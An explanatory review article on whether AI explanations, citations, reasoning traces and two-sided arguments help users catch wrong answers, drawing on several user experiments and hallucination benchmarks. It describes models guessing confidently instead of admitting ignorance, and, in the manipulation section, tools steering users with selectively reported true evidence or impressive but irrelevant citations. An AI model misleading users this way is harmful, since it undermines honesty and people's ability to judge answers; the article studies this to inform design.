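# Do citations and explanations help people resist wrong answers from AI, or make wrong answers more convincing?

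## What would it mean for a citation or an explanation to help a user?

AI epistemic tools are AI systems that people use to find out what is true. They include chatbots, search engines that write an answer instead of listing pages, and assistants that check a claim or summarise the evidence on it. Along with the answer, these tools usually provide reasons, links to web pages, a confidence label, or the text the model wrote while working the problem out. The tools also make mistakes, and this extra information is meant to show users what an answer is based on, so that they should be able to notice when it has no support.

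Even before today's chatbots, people hoped that explanations would help users catch an AI's mistakes. According to *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023), much research on explainable AI rests on the intuition that a person who sees a faulty explanation will examine the answer more closely and be less likely to accept it. The worry is that explanations and citations also make an answer look better founded than it is.

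Suppose someone asks when the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened, and the tool answers 1930 and links to a history of the bridge. The bridge opened in 1932. A user who follows the link finds the right year and rejects the tool's answer, but one who only notices the link may take 1930 more seriously than they would have without it.

A citation or explanation can help a user resist a wrong answer only if the attached material contains some sign of the error, such as a step that does not follow or a page that gives another date. The user then has to look at the material, recognise that sign as evidence of an error and act on it. If any of this fails to happen, the user still has a wrong answer, but now it comes with reasons.

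Vasconcelos and colleagues treat the decision to check an AI's answer as a matter of effort. People can do the task themselves, check the answer, or go along with it, which takes almost no effort. An explanation makes checking more attractive only if it makes checking easier. They point out that in a reading-comprehension task, reading the AI's explanation takes about as much effort as reading the passage, so the explanation saves the user very little work.

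### Reasons, sources and other attachments

A justification is an explanation that gives reasons why the answer is correct, whether or not the model used them. A process explanation claims to show how the model reached its answer, such as by highlighting the lines of a loan application that weighed most in a rejection. A justification is bad if its reasons are false or irrelevant to the answer, which a user who knows something about the subject may notice. Hardly any user can notice when a process explanation is bad because it misdescribes what the model did, since that would take access to the inside of the model.

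A reasoning trace is the text a model writes while working towards its answer. The tool may show it raw or as a summary. It looks like a process explanation, but a user may well read it as a justification and check whether the argument holds. A two-sided explanation gives the case for an answer and the case against it.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) note in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that an explanation would not change the choice of an ideally rational person who already had the facts of the case and the AI's recommendation, because it only reworks that information. On this view, explanations help because real people miss things and get tired. The typical chatbot user, however, asks because they don't have the facts. An explanation can supply new facts, but they come from the same model as the answer, so if the answer is wrong, the explanation may be wrong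 too. A citation, by contrast, usually leads to a page that the model did not write.

A citation can help a user only if the cited page bears on the claim. Citation support means that the page says what the AI claims it says. Users can see at a glance that an answer has a citation, but to check support they have to open the page and read some of it. In the bridge example, the AI cited a page that didn't support its claim. A page that does support a claim can still be wrong, for example by giving the same wrong year, and a correct answer can cite a page that has nothing on the subject.

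Some features affect how cautious the user is without giving grounds for a particular answer. A confidence mark is a word, number, label or colour that shows how sure the system is. A verification prompt is a message or interface step that asks the user to check an answer before accepting it.

### Trust, reliance and the two ways of going wrong

A good deal of early research tested these features roughly by asking people whether they trusted the system more with them than without. Trust is an attitude towards a system or an answer, and researchers usually measure it with a rating. Reliance is what a user does with an answer, and researchers usually measure it by whether the user's final answer matches the AI's. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, stress that trust and reliance can differ. Someone may distrust a system but have to rely on it anyway, or may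 trust it highly because it tends to agree with them, without having judged its advice.

It matters which answers the user relies on, because neither more reliance nor more trust is a goal in itself. There are four cases.

| | User accepts the answer | User rejects the answer |
|---|---|---|
| **AI's answer is right** | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| **AI's answer is wrong** | Over-reliance | Appropriate rejection |

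Over-reliance is accepting an AI answer that is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting one that is right. A helpful feature should reduce both errors, and trust ratings cannot show whether it does. Still fairly few studies measure these errors directly. From 729 search results, Raees and Papangelis found 22 studies that met their criteria, which included an objective measure of appropriate reliance. They classed the interventions' effect as positive in seven studies, negative in five and not explicit in six, so a designer cannot assume that a feature meant to help will do so.

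A user's answer can match the AI's even when the AI had no influence on it. If a user already believed that the bridge opened in 1930, an experimenter can't learn anything about the AI's influence from their agreement with it. Guo and colleagues therefore define the level of reliance as how often a person sides with the AI when the person's own answer was different. To measure this, an experimenter has to know what people would have said without the AI, for example by having them answer once before they see its advice.

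Guo and colleagues also object to the ordinary definition of over-reliance, which covers every case where a user accepts a wrong answer from the AI. If a tool is right 99 times in 100 and the user can't tell which answer is wrong, accepting all 100 is sensible, yet one of them would still count as over-reliance. They reserve the word for following the AI more often than a rational person with the same information would. Their point has some force when the aim is to judge the user, but the ordinary count is the one to use for finding out how many errors get through.

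### Accepting more, or telling right from wrong

The acceptance rate is the share of AI answers that users accept, and it has to be given separately for right and wrong answers. Discrimination is the rate for right answers minus the rate for wrong ones, and it measures how well users tell the two apart. A user who accepts everything or rejects everything has a discrimination of zero. A user who accepts every right answer and rejects every wrong one would score 100 percentage points.

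A citation or explanation can make people more willing to accept whatever the AI produces, widen the gap between how often they accept right answers and how often they accept wrong ones, or do some of both. According to a summary by Vasconcelos and colleagues, earlier experiments suggest that explanations often raise acceptance of right and wrong answers alike.

Both effects feed into final accuracy, the share of questions on which the user ends up right. On a yes-or-no question, rejecting the AI's answer means giving the other one, so a user can end up right either by accepting a right answer or by rejecting a wrong one. If p is the AI's accuracy, then:

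**final accuracy = p × (acceptance of right answers) + (1 − p) × (1 − acceptance of wrong answers)**

With open questions the second term is too generous. Someone who rejects 1930 may go on to guess 1935, or give up.

In an invented example, an AI answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions and gets 800 right, so p is 0.8. One group of users sees only the answers. Two other groups see the same answers, each with a different feature added.

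| | Bare answers | Feature A | Feature B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 70% (560 of 800) | 90% (720 of 800) | 80% (640 of 800) |
| Wrong answers accepted | 40% (80 of 200) | 60% (120 of 200) | 20% (40 of 200) |
| Discrimination | 30 points | 30 points | 60 points |
| Final accuracy | 68% | 80% | 80% |

With bare answers, final accuracy is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.6, or 68%. Feature A raises it to 80%, which would look like a success if final accuracy were the only result reported. But users now accept 120 of the AI's errors, up from 80, and are no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Accuracy rises because they accept more of the AI's answers, most of which are right. They would also have scored 80% by accepting every answer unread. Feature B produces the same final accuracy, but users accept only 40 errors.

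The gain from Feature A follows a general pattern. If the AI's accuracy is p and a feature raises the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers by the same amount, final accuracy rises by that amount multiplied by (2p − 1), which is positive whenever the AI is right more than half the time. When the two increases differ, final accuracy still rises as long as the increase for wrong answers, in percentage points, is less than p/(1 − p) times the increase for right ones. At 80% accuracy, that ratio is 4.

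Guo and colleagues make a similar separation more formally. They compare real users with an imaginary rational person who sides with the AI just as often but picks the best occasions to do so. They call the users' shortfall against that person discrimination loss. Any further loss comes from siding with the AI too often or too seldom. In many experiments, people with AI help do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, which suggests that they should have followed it more. Yet when researchers break down the losses, the main one comes from people accepting the AI's mistakes. Guo and colleagues' distinction shows that both findings can be true if people follow the AI on the wrong occasions.

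Users can show some discrimination without the help of citations or explanations. If people know the right answer to 75% of the questions the AI gets right and 75% of those it gets wrong, and never look at its output, their answers will match 75% of its right answers and 25% of its wrong ones, a discrimination of 50 points. Measuring what a feature adds therefore requires comparing users who have it with similar users who don't.

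### Why better models do not settle the question

As the AI gets more accurate, the ratio p/(1 − p) grows, reaching 19 at 95% accuracy. A feature could then raise acceptance of wrong answers by 18 percentage points for every point it adds to acceptance of right answers, and final accuracy would still rise slightly. Although a more accurate AI makes fewer errors, a measure of overall success becomes steadily worse at showing when users have stopped catching them.

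Leading models also still guess when they do not know. The evaluation firm Artificial Analysis measures this with a benchmark that Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced: 6,000 difficult factual questions on 42 topics, from law to software. The models work from memory, without search, under an instruction to answer only if confident. The benchmark's "hallucination rate" takes all the questions a model did not get fully right and gives the share on which it offered a wrong answer instead of a partial one or an admission that it did not know. (It is easy to misread as the share of all answers that are wrong, which is usually much lower.)

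In November 2025, Grok 4 and GPT-5 shared the best accuracy on this test, 39%, with guessing rates of 64% and 81% respectively. Artificial Analysis has since listed Claude Fable 5.1 at 67%, but the comparison is rough because the firm has revised the benchmark over the year.

Guessing has fallen much less evenly. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (Artificial Analysis, late October 2026) reports guessing rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, but 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, mid-November 2026) reports higher rates for OpenAI's next release, with 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol.

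These rates can be used to estimate how often the answers a user receives are wrong. The benchmark's main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Opus 5.5's score of 48 and guessing rate of 50% imply that it got about 65% of the questions right and 17% wrong, so roughly one in five of the answers it gave was wrong. For Gemini 4 Carbon, the figure is about 7%. These are not estimates of everyday error rates, because the questions are deliberately hard and a tool that can search the web should do better on many of them. But they show that a strong model will often give an answer when it could have said it didn't know. Unless something attached to the answer shows that it is a guess, the user has little way to tell.

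### When influence becomes manipulation

The errors discussed so far have been accidents, but an AI epistemic tool can also steer people towards a particular belief because its owner, an advertiser or someone who has planted material for it to find wants them to hold it. Such a party cares about whether users accept one chosen answer, not about average accuracy. If that answer is false, Feature A in the invented example raises the chance that users accept it from 40% to 60%, while the tool's overall record improves.

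Manipulation here means influencing a user by means other than giving them good reasons, whether or not anyone intends it. An honest mistake is not manipulation if its evidence is laid out openly. Strong persuasion is not manipulation either, if it relies on good evidence.

A tool can, on the other hand, manipulate a user with true statements. Suppose a user asks whether a supplement improves memory. Ten trials have tested it, and one found a benefit. The tool describes that trial accurately, with a working link, and omits the other nine. Every sentence is true and the citation fully supports the claim, but the user comes away with a belief that the evidence doesn't justify, because the tool reported only the favorable trial. Something similar happens if a tool truthfully reports that it consulted fourteen sources when none of them bears on the question. The number impresses the user but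 gives them no reason to believe the answer.

A feature that makes users more likely to accept right and wrong answers alike isn't necessarily manipulative. An accurate notice that a system gets 95% of similar questions right gives users a good reason to accept more of its answers, even though it doesn't help them identify the wrong ones. To distinguish manipulative features from legitimate ones, an experimenter can keep a feature's appearance but remove its substance, for instance by replacing the supporting page behind a link with an irrelevant one. If users accept the claim just as readily, the content of the page was not what persuaded them.

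## Do explanations lead people to accept wrong answers?

Feature A in the invented example made users accept more of the AI's answers, right and wrong, without making them better at telling the two apart. The best-known evidence that real explanations have a similar effect comes from *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021), an experiment with an AI that was about as good at the tasks as its users. The researchers recruited 1,626 people online for one of three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive or negative, judging the same for book reviews, or answering logic questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test.

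The researchers picked test items on which the AI and people would be about equally accurate. The AI was right on 84% of the 50 reviews in each set, and people working alone in pilot tests had scored 87% on the beer reviews and 85% on the book reviews. On 20 LSAT questions, the AI scored 65% and people 67%. When accuracy is this close, a person and an AI can each correct some of the other's mistakes, so simply following the AI is a poor strategy. On the review tasks, it would also have lost participants a special bonus, which required a score above 90%.

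Some participants worked alone. Others saw the AI's recommendation with its confidence as a percentage, and the remaining groups saw an explanation as well. For the reviews, the explanation was a highlight on the words that had most influenced the AI, or on a phrase that one of the researchers had chosen as convincing. No automatic method could produce sensible explanations for the LSAT, so a researcher wrote a short argument for every option, including the wrong ones, in the same tone throughout. (Some versions of the explanations also made the case for a second answer.)

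On beer reviews, people working alone scored 82%, while those who saw the AI's recommendations and its confidence in them scored 89%, higher than the AI's own 84%. The group that also saw an explanation of the recommended answer scored 88%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. No kind of explanation significantly improved overall accuracy on any of the three tasks.

That result was flat on the beer reviews and the LSAT questions because two opposite changes roughly cancelled out. People who saw an explanation did better than the confidence-only group when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong. Suppose explanations lead a participant to accept one more right recommendation and one more wrong one. The participant's score stays the same, but because the AI was right on 42 beer reviews and wrong on only 8, the acceptance rate rises by 2.4 percentage points for right answers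 and 12.5 points for wrong ones.

The evidence that explanations help people when the AI is right and hurt them when it is wrong is weaker than the evidence that overall accuracy stays about the same. Bansal and colleagues ran their significance tests on overall accuracy, and on book reviews, people with explanations were 5% more accurate than people without them when the AI was wrong. Most of the AI's mistakes on book reviews were ones that people working alone rarely made. Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants saw the AI fail on easy items and learned to rely on it less. Of the participants working on book reviews, 30% reported mostly ignoring the AI, compared with 11% of those answering LSAT questions.

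Participants in an early pilot complained about the quality of the explanations, but phrases that the researcher picked by hand did not significantly improve accuracy over the automatic highlights, although more participants rated them useful (53% against 38% on the beer reviews). This may be because the researcher chose the most convincing phrase for each verdict and wrote a plausible argument for each LSAT option. Explanations for wrong answers were therefore as polished as those for right ones, and contained hardly any sign of the error. Few participants were looking for errors. Of the accounts that Bansal and colleagues sampled, 42% mentioned using the explanations, and 5% described using them to check the AI's reasoning. On the reviews, more than a quarter of those who used the highlights did so to read faster.

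### Why earlier experiments looked better

Before 2021, several experiments had found that people became more accurate when an AI explained its answers. Bansal and colleagues reviewed these experiments and found that, wherever the figures allowed a comparison, the AI alone would have been more accurate than the people it helped, with or without explanations. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51.1% of the time, which is close to guessing. They were right 74.6% of the time with the AI's help, while the AI alone was right 87.0% of the time. In another, on guessing people's income bracket, people were right 65% of the time alone and 73% with the AI's help, while the AI alone was right 75% of the time.

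In the hotel experiment, as with Feature A, people could raise their scores just by agreeing with the AI more often. Following it every time would have taken them from 74.6% to 87.0%. But in the beer-review task, complete agreement would have lowered the confidence-only group's score from 89% to 84%. These people already accepted most of the AI's right answers, so persuading them to agree more would mostly have led them to accept wrong ones. Bansal and colleagues' criticism shows that overall accuracy was a poor test of the earlier explanations, not that the explanations were useless.

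### What the pooled results add

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. To compare results across tasks, they used Hedges' g, which divides the difference between groups by the spread of individual scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. People with AI help did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). Neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence significantly changed either result.

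What did matter was who was better at the task to begin with. Where people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both of them (g = 0.46). Where the AI was ahead, adding a person made things worse than leaving the AI alone (g = −0.54). One research team had used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an equally accurate AI on several tasks, which makes the contrast easy to see:

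| | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI. If so, users most need to know the subject well enough to notice errors, and that knowledge is hard for an explanation to provide. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers spend less effort on explanations and more on how to divide the work between people and AI.

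That advice goes somewhat beyond the evidence. The analysis mostly compares experiments that used explanations with other experiments that didn't, and these also differ in many other ways. It measures overall performance, so it can't distinguish explanations that have no effect from explanations that help when the AI is right and hurt when it is wrong, as they did with the beer reviews.

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) provides a more direct comparison, pooling 27 articles in which separate groups did the same task with and without explanations. People given AI advice with explanations did 0.52 standard deviations better than people with no help. They did only 0.09 standard deviations better than people given AI advice without explanations, so nearly all the benefit came from the advice itself. In Bansal and colleagues' beer-review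 task, where scores had a standard deviation of five or six percentage points, an effect of 0.09 would be about half a percentage point.

Even 0.09 is probably too high. Haag rated each study's risk of bias with a standard checklist, which covers matters such as whether the researchers assigned people to groups properly at random, whether they dropped participants afterwards, and whether they had fixed their analysis in advance. The measured benefit of explanations rose with the risk:

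| Risk of bias | Benefit of explanations over AI advice alone (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Low | 0.05 (not significant) |
| Some concerns | 0.11 |
| High | 0.28 |

Only four studies were high-risk, but without them the pooled benefit was 0.07 and no longer statistically significant. The comparison of AI advice with no help showed no such trend, so weak methods don't explain why AI advice is useful, but they may well account for part of the apparent benefit of explanations.

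Haag also found no significant difference between three kinds of explanation: marking the inputs that mattered most, showing similar cases, and showing what would have changed the AI's answer. However, results varied considerably between studies, and a few studies account for most of that variation. Chatbots normally offer a different kind of explanation, a few fluent paragraphs on why their answer is correct.

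### Written reasons from a language model

*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) tested such paragraphs on a real task, screening entries for MIT Solve. This programme at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology runs competitions for projects that tackle social problems. In the experiment, 228 evaluators made 3,002 decisions on 48 submissions. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute, 72 of the evaluators were experts and 156 were volunteers from the wider community, and the entries came from a 2024 challenge on health equity. One group worked without AI, another saw a language model's recommendation to pass or reject each entry, and a third saw the recommendation with the model's written reasons.

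In the 2025 version of their paper, Lane and colleagues reported that evaluators made better decisions with AI recommendations than without them, whether or not the recommendations came with written reasons. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, quotes a later version in which bare recommendations improved decisions but recommendations with reasons did not. In both versions, adding reasons made evaluators more likely to go along with the model but did not improve their decisions over the bare recommendation.

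Wright reports that evaluators who saw reasons were especially ready to follow the model's recommendation to reject an entry, and that they turned down substantially more entries that a panel of experts thought should advance. *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, an account of the same paper by the technology firm Okoone, adds that these evaluators also let through fewer entries that the panel would have rejected. The reasons therefore increased one kind of mistake and reduced the other by pushing people towards rejection. That is a drawback in a search for unusual ideas but might suit a bank looking for fraud.

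Okoone also reports that both groups that saw the model's recommendations agreed with it about 75% of the time overall. The group that did not see them, and so was not influenced by the model, agreed with it 54% of the time. These overall rates don't show the important difference between the two AI groups, which was in which recommendations they followed.

In this experiment, a "right" answer is one that agrees with the expert panel. Nobody knows which of the 48 projects would have succeeded, and an evaluator who disagreed with the panel may have had good reasons. This matters less for comparing the groups, because they all judged the same entries by the same standard. But evaluators who doubted the model's reasoning could not settle the matter by looking up a fact.

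Lane and colleagues explain the result by suggesting that evaluators took good presentation as a sign that an argument was sound. People followed the model more when its reasons were persuasive and consistent across the judging criteria. The later version, as quoted by Wright, describes the reasons as "substituting persuasive text for independent verification". De Freitas, Israeli and colleagues (2026), in *Innovating with Generative AI*, therefore advise organisations to withhold an AI's reasons when people screen ideas. The advice seems reasonable for that setting, but extending it to every question people ask a chatbot would be a mistake, because many of those questions have answers that users could check.

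Another experiment from 2026 suggests that whether explanations help depends on the task. Ruth Cohen of Bar-Ilan University and colleagues found that in a visual reasoning task, people recovered from 16.2% of the AI's mistakes when it explained its answers in prose, and from 37.5% when they saw its estimated probability of being right. The first version of their paper was titled "The Persuasion Paradox". In August they posted a revision with a new title and without the word "persuasion", as SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026) recounts. The revision kept both percentages, but the difference across the four kinds of support just missed statistical significance (p = 0.055), and the new abstract concluded that no single kind works everywhere. Even the first version had reported that the language model's explanations gave the highest accuracy and the best recovery from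 errors on logic problems set in words.

### Where explanations have helped

The best case for explanations comes from people who inspect things for a living. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments. In one, 48 workers at a Siemens electronics factory looked for defects in 200 pictures of circuit boards. In the other, 113 American radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. Everyone saw the AI's score, from 0 to 100, for how likely each image was to be free of problems. Participants were randomly assigned to see the score alone or with a heatmap, which coloured the parts of the image that counted most towards the score.

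Heatmaps raised balanced accuracy, the average of a person's accuracy on faulty and on faultless images, in both experiments. Splitting the results by whether the AI was right shows that the two groups improved in different ways:

| | Workers, score only | Workers, with heatmap | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, with heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right predictions accepted | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
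| Wrong predictions accepted | 13.6% | 3.1% | 42.3% | 49.2% |
| Discrimination | 79.9 points | 95.5 points | 30.1 points | 32.9 points |
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |

With explanations, the factory workers accepted more right predictions and far fewer wrong ones. The radiologists accepted more of both, and their ability to tell right predictions from wrong ones hardly changed. Their accuracy rose mainly because they overruled the AI less often when it was right. They found 90.4% of the X-rays with lesions both with and without the heatmap.

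The figures for wrong predictions need some caution because Senoner and colleagues' accuracy figures imply that the AI made only five mistakes in each set of images. A different five might have given a different result. Still, the gain in the factory was large and the researchers registered their plan for the experiment in advance, so the gain is hard to dismiss as noise.

Expertise doesn't explain much of the workers' success. When Senoner and colleagues repeated the factory task with people recruited online, heatmaps improved balanced accuracy by 6.3 points, nearly as much as the 7.7 points among the workers. The radiologists had 13.5 years of experience on average and still accepted more wrong predictions with heatmaps than without. Knowledge does generally help people resist an AI's mistakes. Zewe (2026), in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports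 that non-experts deferred to an AI on skin-cancer diagnosis even when it was wrong, while clinicians were more likely to catch its errors. But this doesn't show that explanations make experts better at catching errors.

The kind of explanation, and what a user could do with it, probably mattered more. A heatmap on a circuit board shows workers where to look. They could also compare the board with a picture of a faultless one, so a glance was often enough to see whether a component was missing. Workers with heatmaps took no longer per image than those without, so the heatmap met Vasconcelos and colleagues' condition that an explanation should make checking easier. A shadow on an X-ray is harder to judge by looking again at the same spot.

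The highlights on beer reviews also showed people where to look, but the text they needed was often elsewhere in the review. Bansal and colleagues give the example of a review with a positive first sentence and a negative ending. If the AI highlights the opening, a reader may stop there and miss the part that shows the AI is wrong. People can spot a missing component by looking where it should be, but they have to read a whole review to judge its verdict. The written reasons in the MIT Solve experiment gave evaluators even less to check, because no part of a proposal shows whether it will succeed.

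People might also learn from experience which explanations to believe, provided they find out when the AI was wrong. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human—AI synergy*, reexamined the 74 papers behind Vaccaro and colleagues' analysis and found that only 10 included conditions in which participants learned the correct answer after each case. With explanations but no feedback of this kind, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31). With both explanations and feedback, they tended to do better (g = 0.3), though the range of plausible values includes zero. This result is promising but tentative, because no experiment varied the feedback at random and only 24 results combined it with explanations.

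Chatbot users are seldom told afterwards which answers were wrong. Bansal and colleagues' participants got this feedback after every item in the review tasks, and drew different lessons from it. One person judging book reviews stopped relying on the AI, called Marvin in the experiment, after accepting two of its wrong answers, and from then on read every review carefully. Another, judging beer reviews, started out working independently and got several wrong: "I just switched to going with Marvin's recommendation every time." That participant had learned that the AI was fairly reliable, and then accepted all of its remaining mistakes.

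## Does showing the model's reasoning, or both sides of the case, help people catch mistakes?

Many chatbots now show users a reasoning trace or a summary of one. Users may be able to spot a mistake in it, but someone who couldn't have solved the problem may see only competent-looking work. An explanation that presents both sides instead supplies objections the user might not have thought of.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati tested both approaches in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026). They used mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology, and recruited high-school graduates, who would know the vocabulary but mostly couldn't solve the problems. Each participant judged four right and four wrong answers from DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model whose raw traces are visible. Participants earned 25 cents for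 each correct judgment.

The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five conditions. One group saw only the problem and the answer. The others also saw R1's full trace, a short summary of it, a justification of the answer, or a two-sided explanation. A different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote the justifications and two-sided explanations from only the problem and the answer.

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discrimination | Share of accepted answers that were wrong |
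|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points | 47.3% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points | 43.6% |
| Justification | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points | 43.9% |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points | 40.9% |

In the study by Palod and colleagues, people who saw the model's reasoning trace accepted wrong answers about as often as people who saw only the answer, but accepted right answers 15 percentage points more often. They told right answers from wrong ones as well as people who saw two-sided explanations did. Compared with traces, two-sided explanations led people to accept about seven points fewer of both the right and the wrong answers. These results don't support the paper's conclusion that traces and justifications are "persuasive but not informative" and that only two-sided explanations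 improve people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

The last column shows what the paper calls "false trust", which was highest when people had no explanation. This contradicts the paper's introduction, which reports that traces and justifications significantly increased false trust over that baseline. False trust can also fall while people accept more wrong answers. With a justification, people accepted more wrong answers than they did with the bare answer, but false trust fell from 47.3% to 43.9% because their acceptance of right answers rose even more.

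With 25 people per condition, each figure for wrong answers rests on about 100 judgments. Palod and colleagues compared two-sided explanations with each of the other conditions, and found only one significant difference in how often people accepted wrong answers. People accepted 46.9% of them with two-sided explanations and 58.0% with justifications (p = 0.017). The best and worst conditions for discrimination were only 15 points apart, while the margin of error on the difference between any two conditions is about 19 points, by a rough calculation that treats every judgment as independent.

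The evidence that two-sided explanations beat no explanation is also weak. People's judgments were correct 60.4% of the time with two-sided explanations and 53.1% of the time with none. This difference is significant in one of the paper's statistical models (p = 0.032), but the simple difference of 7.3 points has a 95% confidence interval from −2.6 to 17.0. Overall, there is some reason to prefer a two-sided explanation to a one-sided justification when accepting an error would do serious harm. The experiment is too small to show whether reasoning traces or two-sided explanations work better, and it leaves some doubt about whether either is better than showing the answer alone.

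Palod and colleagues suggest that two-sided explanations help most when people are unsure of their own ability. Among participants who thought they might solve a problem with more time, those shown two-sided explanations did best, judging 64.0% of answers correctly. But on problems that people said they could not solve, those shown the trace did best, at 58.9%, compared with 56.7% for a two-sided explanation, 51.2% for a justification and 46.7% for the answer alone. These subgroups are even smaller, so the ranking may be due to chance.

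After each problem, participants said whether the explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They said yes for 83.0% of the justifications and 56.5% of the traces. But DeepSeek V3 wrote the justifications without seeing R1's working, so they could not have shown how R1 reached its answers. Participants seem to have rated how clear the text was instead.

When participants found a reasoning trace helpful, they accepted the answer 86.7% of the time, and 55.8% of their judgments were correct. When they didn't find it helpful, they accepted 35.6% of the answers, and 66.7% of their judgments were correct. Being unable to follow the trace may have been a rough warning that the answer was wrong, since slightly more than half of the answers with unhelpful traces were wrong.

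### The price of hearing both sides

An earlier experiment shows more clearly what users lose when they see both sides. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 crowdworkers to judge whether claims were true or false. The claims came from a game in which players use Wikipedia to write statements meant to fool other players. Each participant judged 20 claims in one of five conditions, with 16 people per condition.

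Some participants saw only the claim. Others also saw ten Wikipedia paragraphs that a search system had picked, a ChatGPT explanation that gave a verdict, or both. The remaining group saw a two-sided explanation, in which ChatGPT argued both that the claim was true and that it was false, without giving an overall verdict. ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, gave the right verdict on 78% of the claims.

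| | Users' accuracy when ChatGPT's verdict was right | Users' accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia paragraphs | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Two-sided explanation | 73% | 56% |
| Paragraphs and explanation | 87% | 43% |

People who saw an ordinary explanation sided with ChatGPT on 65% of the claims it got wrong, so they did worse on those claims than if they had guessed at random. They also spent about as long on claims with a wrong explanation as on claims with a right one, which suggests that the mistakes didn't make them look more carefully. Many said that the explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted Wikipedia, or that they went along with it because they knew nothing about the subject.

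This problem doesn't show in the overall scores. People were right 74% of the time with explanations, 73% with the Wikipedia paragraphs, and 59% with the claim alone. Explanations were also faster to use than the paragraphs, taking about one minute per claim instead of two and a half.

Compared with ordinary explanations, two-sided ones raised people's accuracy by 21 points on the claims ChatGPT got wrong and lowered it by 14 points on those it got right. Because ChatGPT was right on most claims, the loss outweighs the gain. Weighting the results by ChatGPT's 78% accuracy gives people an overall accuracy of about 69% with two-sided explanations, about six points lower than with ordinary ones. If people's behaviour stayed the same, two-sided explanations would improve overall accuracy only with an AI that was right less than 60% of the time.

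The rates in Palod and colleagues' experiment put that crossover at about 64%. Half of the answers there were wrong, so their test favoured two-sided explanations over justifications. Suppose instead that a tool gives 1,000 answers and 950 are right. At the same acceptance rates, replacing justifications with two-sided explanations would stop users from accepting five or six errors, but they would also reject about 60 more right answers. Someone checking a drug dose might gladly make that trade. Someone settling a pub quiz probably wouldn't. (The rates would probably change with a more reliable tool, as users learned how often it was right.)

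Two-sided explanations are hard to use partly because a language model can write a plausible case for either side on request. One false claim in Si and colleagues' experiment was that Joe Torre ranks third in wins among all baseball managers. ChatGPT wrote that he ranks third when arguing for the claim and fifth when arguing against it, both times "according to the evidence from Wikipedia". Torre ranks fifth, but a reader who doesn't know that and can't see the Wikipedia page has little basis for choosing between the two explanations.

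Sometimes the weaker side is easy to spot. One true claim was that a single spacecraft has visited Neptune and that the planet has more than 13 moons. ChatGPT argued against it by claiming that proposals for future missions meant more than one spacecraft had already visited, and that 14 moons contradicted "more than 13".

When participants explained their decisions, 41.8% said they relied on which side seemed stronger. In another 26.9% of the explanations, both sides had supported the same answer, because ChatGPT sometimes failed to argue its assigned side. People shown ordinary explanations also often caught a wrong verdict because the explanation contradicted it. A stronger model would presumably argue the wrong side better, removing one of the most useful clues.

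When an answer is right, even a capable model arguing against it may find nothing specific to object to. Palod and colleagues give an example where R1 solved an integral correctly. The case against its answer lists possible mistakes, such as a sign error, but identifies none in the solution. A careful reader might take the lack of a specific error as a sign that the answer is right, but a less careful one sees a long paragraph of objections.

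A larger experiment found no benefit from presenting both sides. In *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, Kornowicz (2024) gave 375 people in Germany 20 facts about each of four strangers and asked how likely each stranger was to earn more than the median income. Some participants got help from a simple statistical model. In one condition, they couldn't see the model's estimate but could click to see which facts pointed towards a high income and which pointed away from it.

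Kornowicz scored the estimates by their average squared distance from the truth, so lower scores are better. Always answering 50% would score 0.25. People who could open the evidence for and against scored 0.230, the worst of the five groups. People with no help scored 0.200, and those who saw only the model's estimate scored 0.173. The differences were not statistically significant, so they don't show that the evidence made people's estimates worse.

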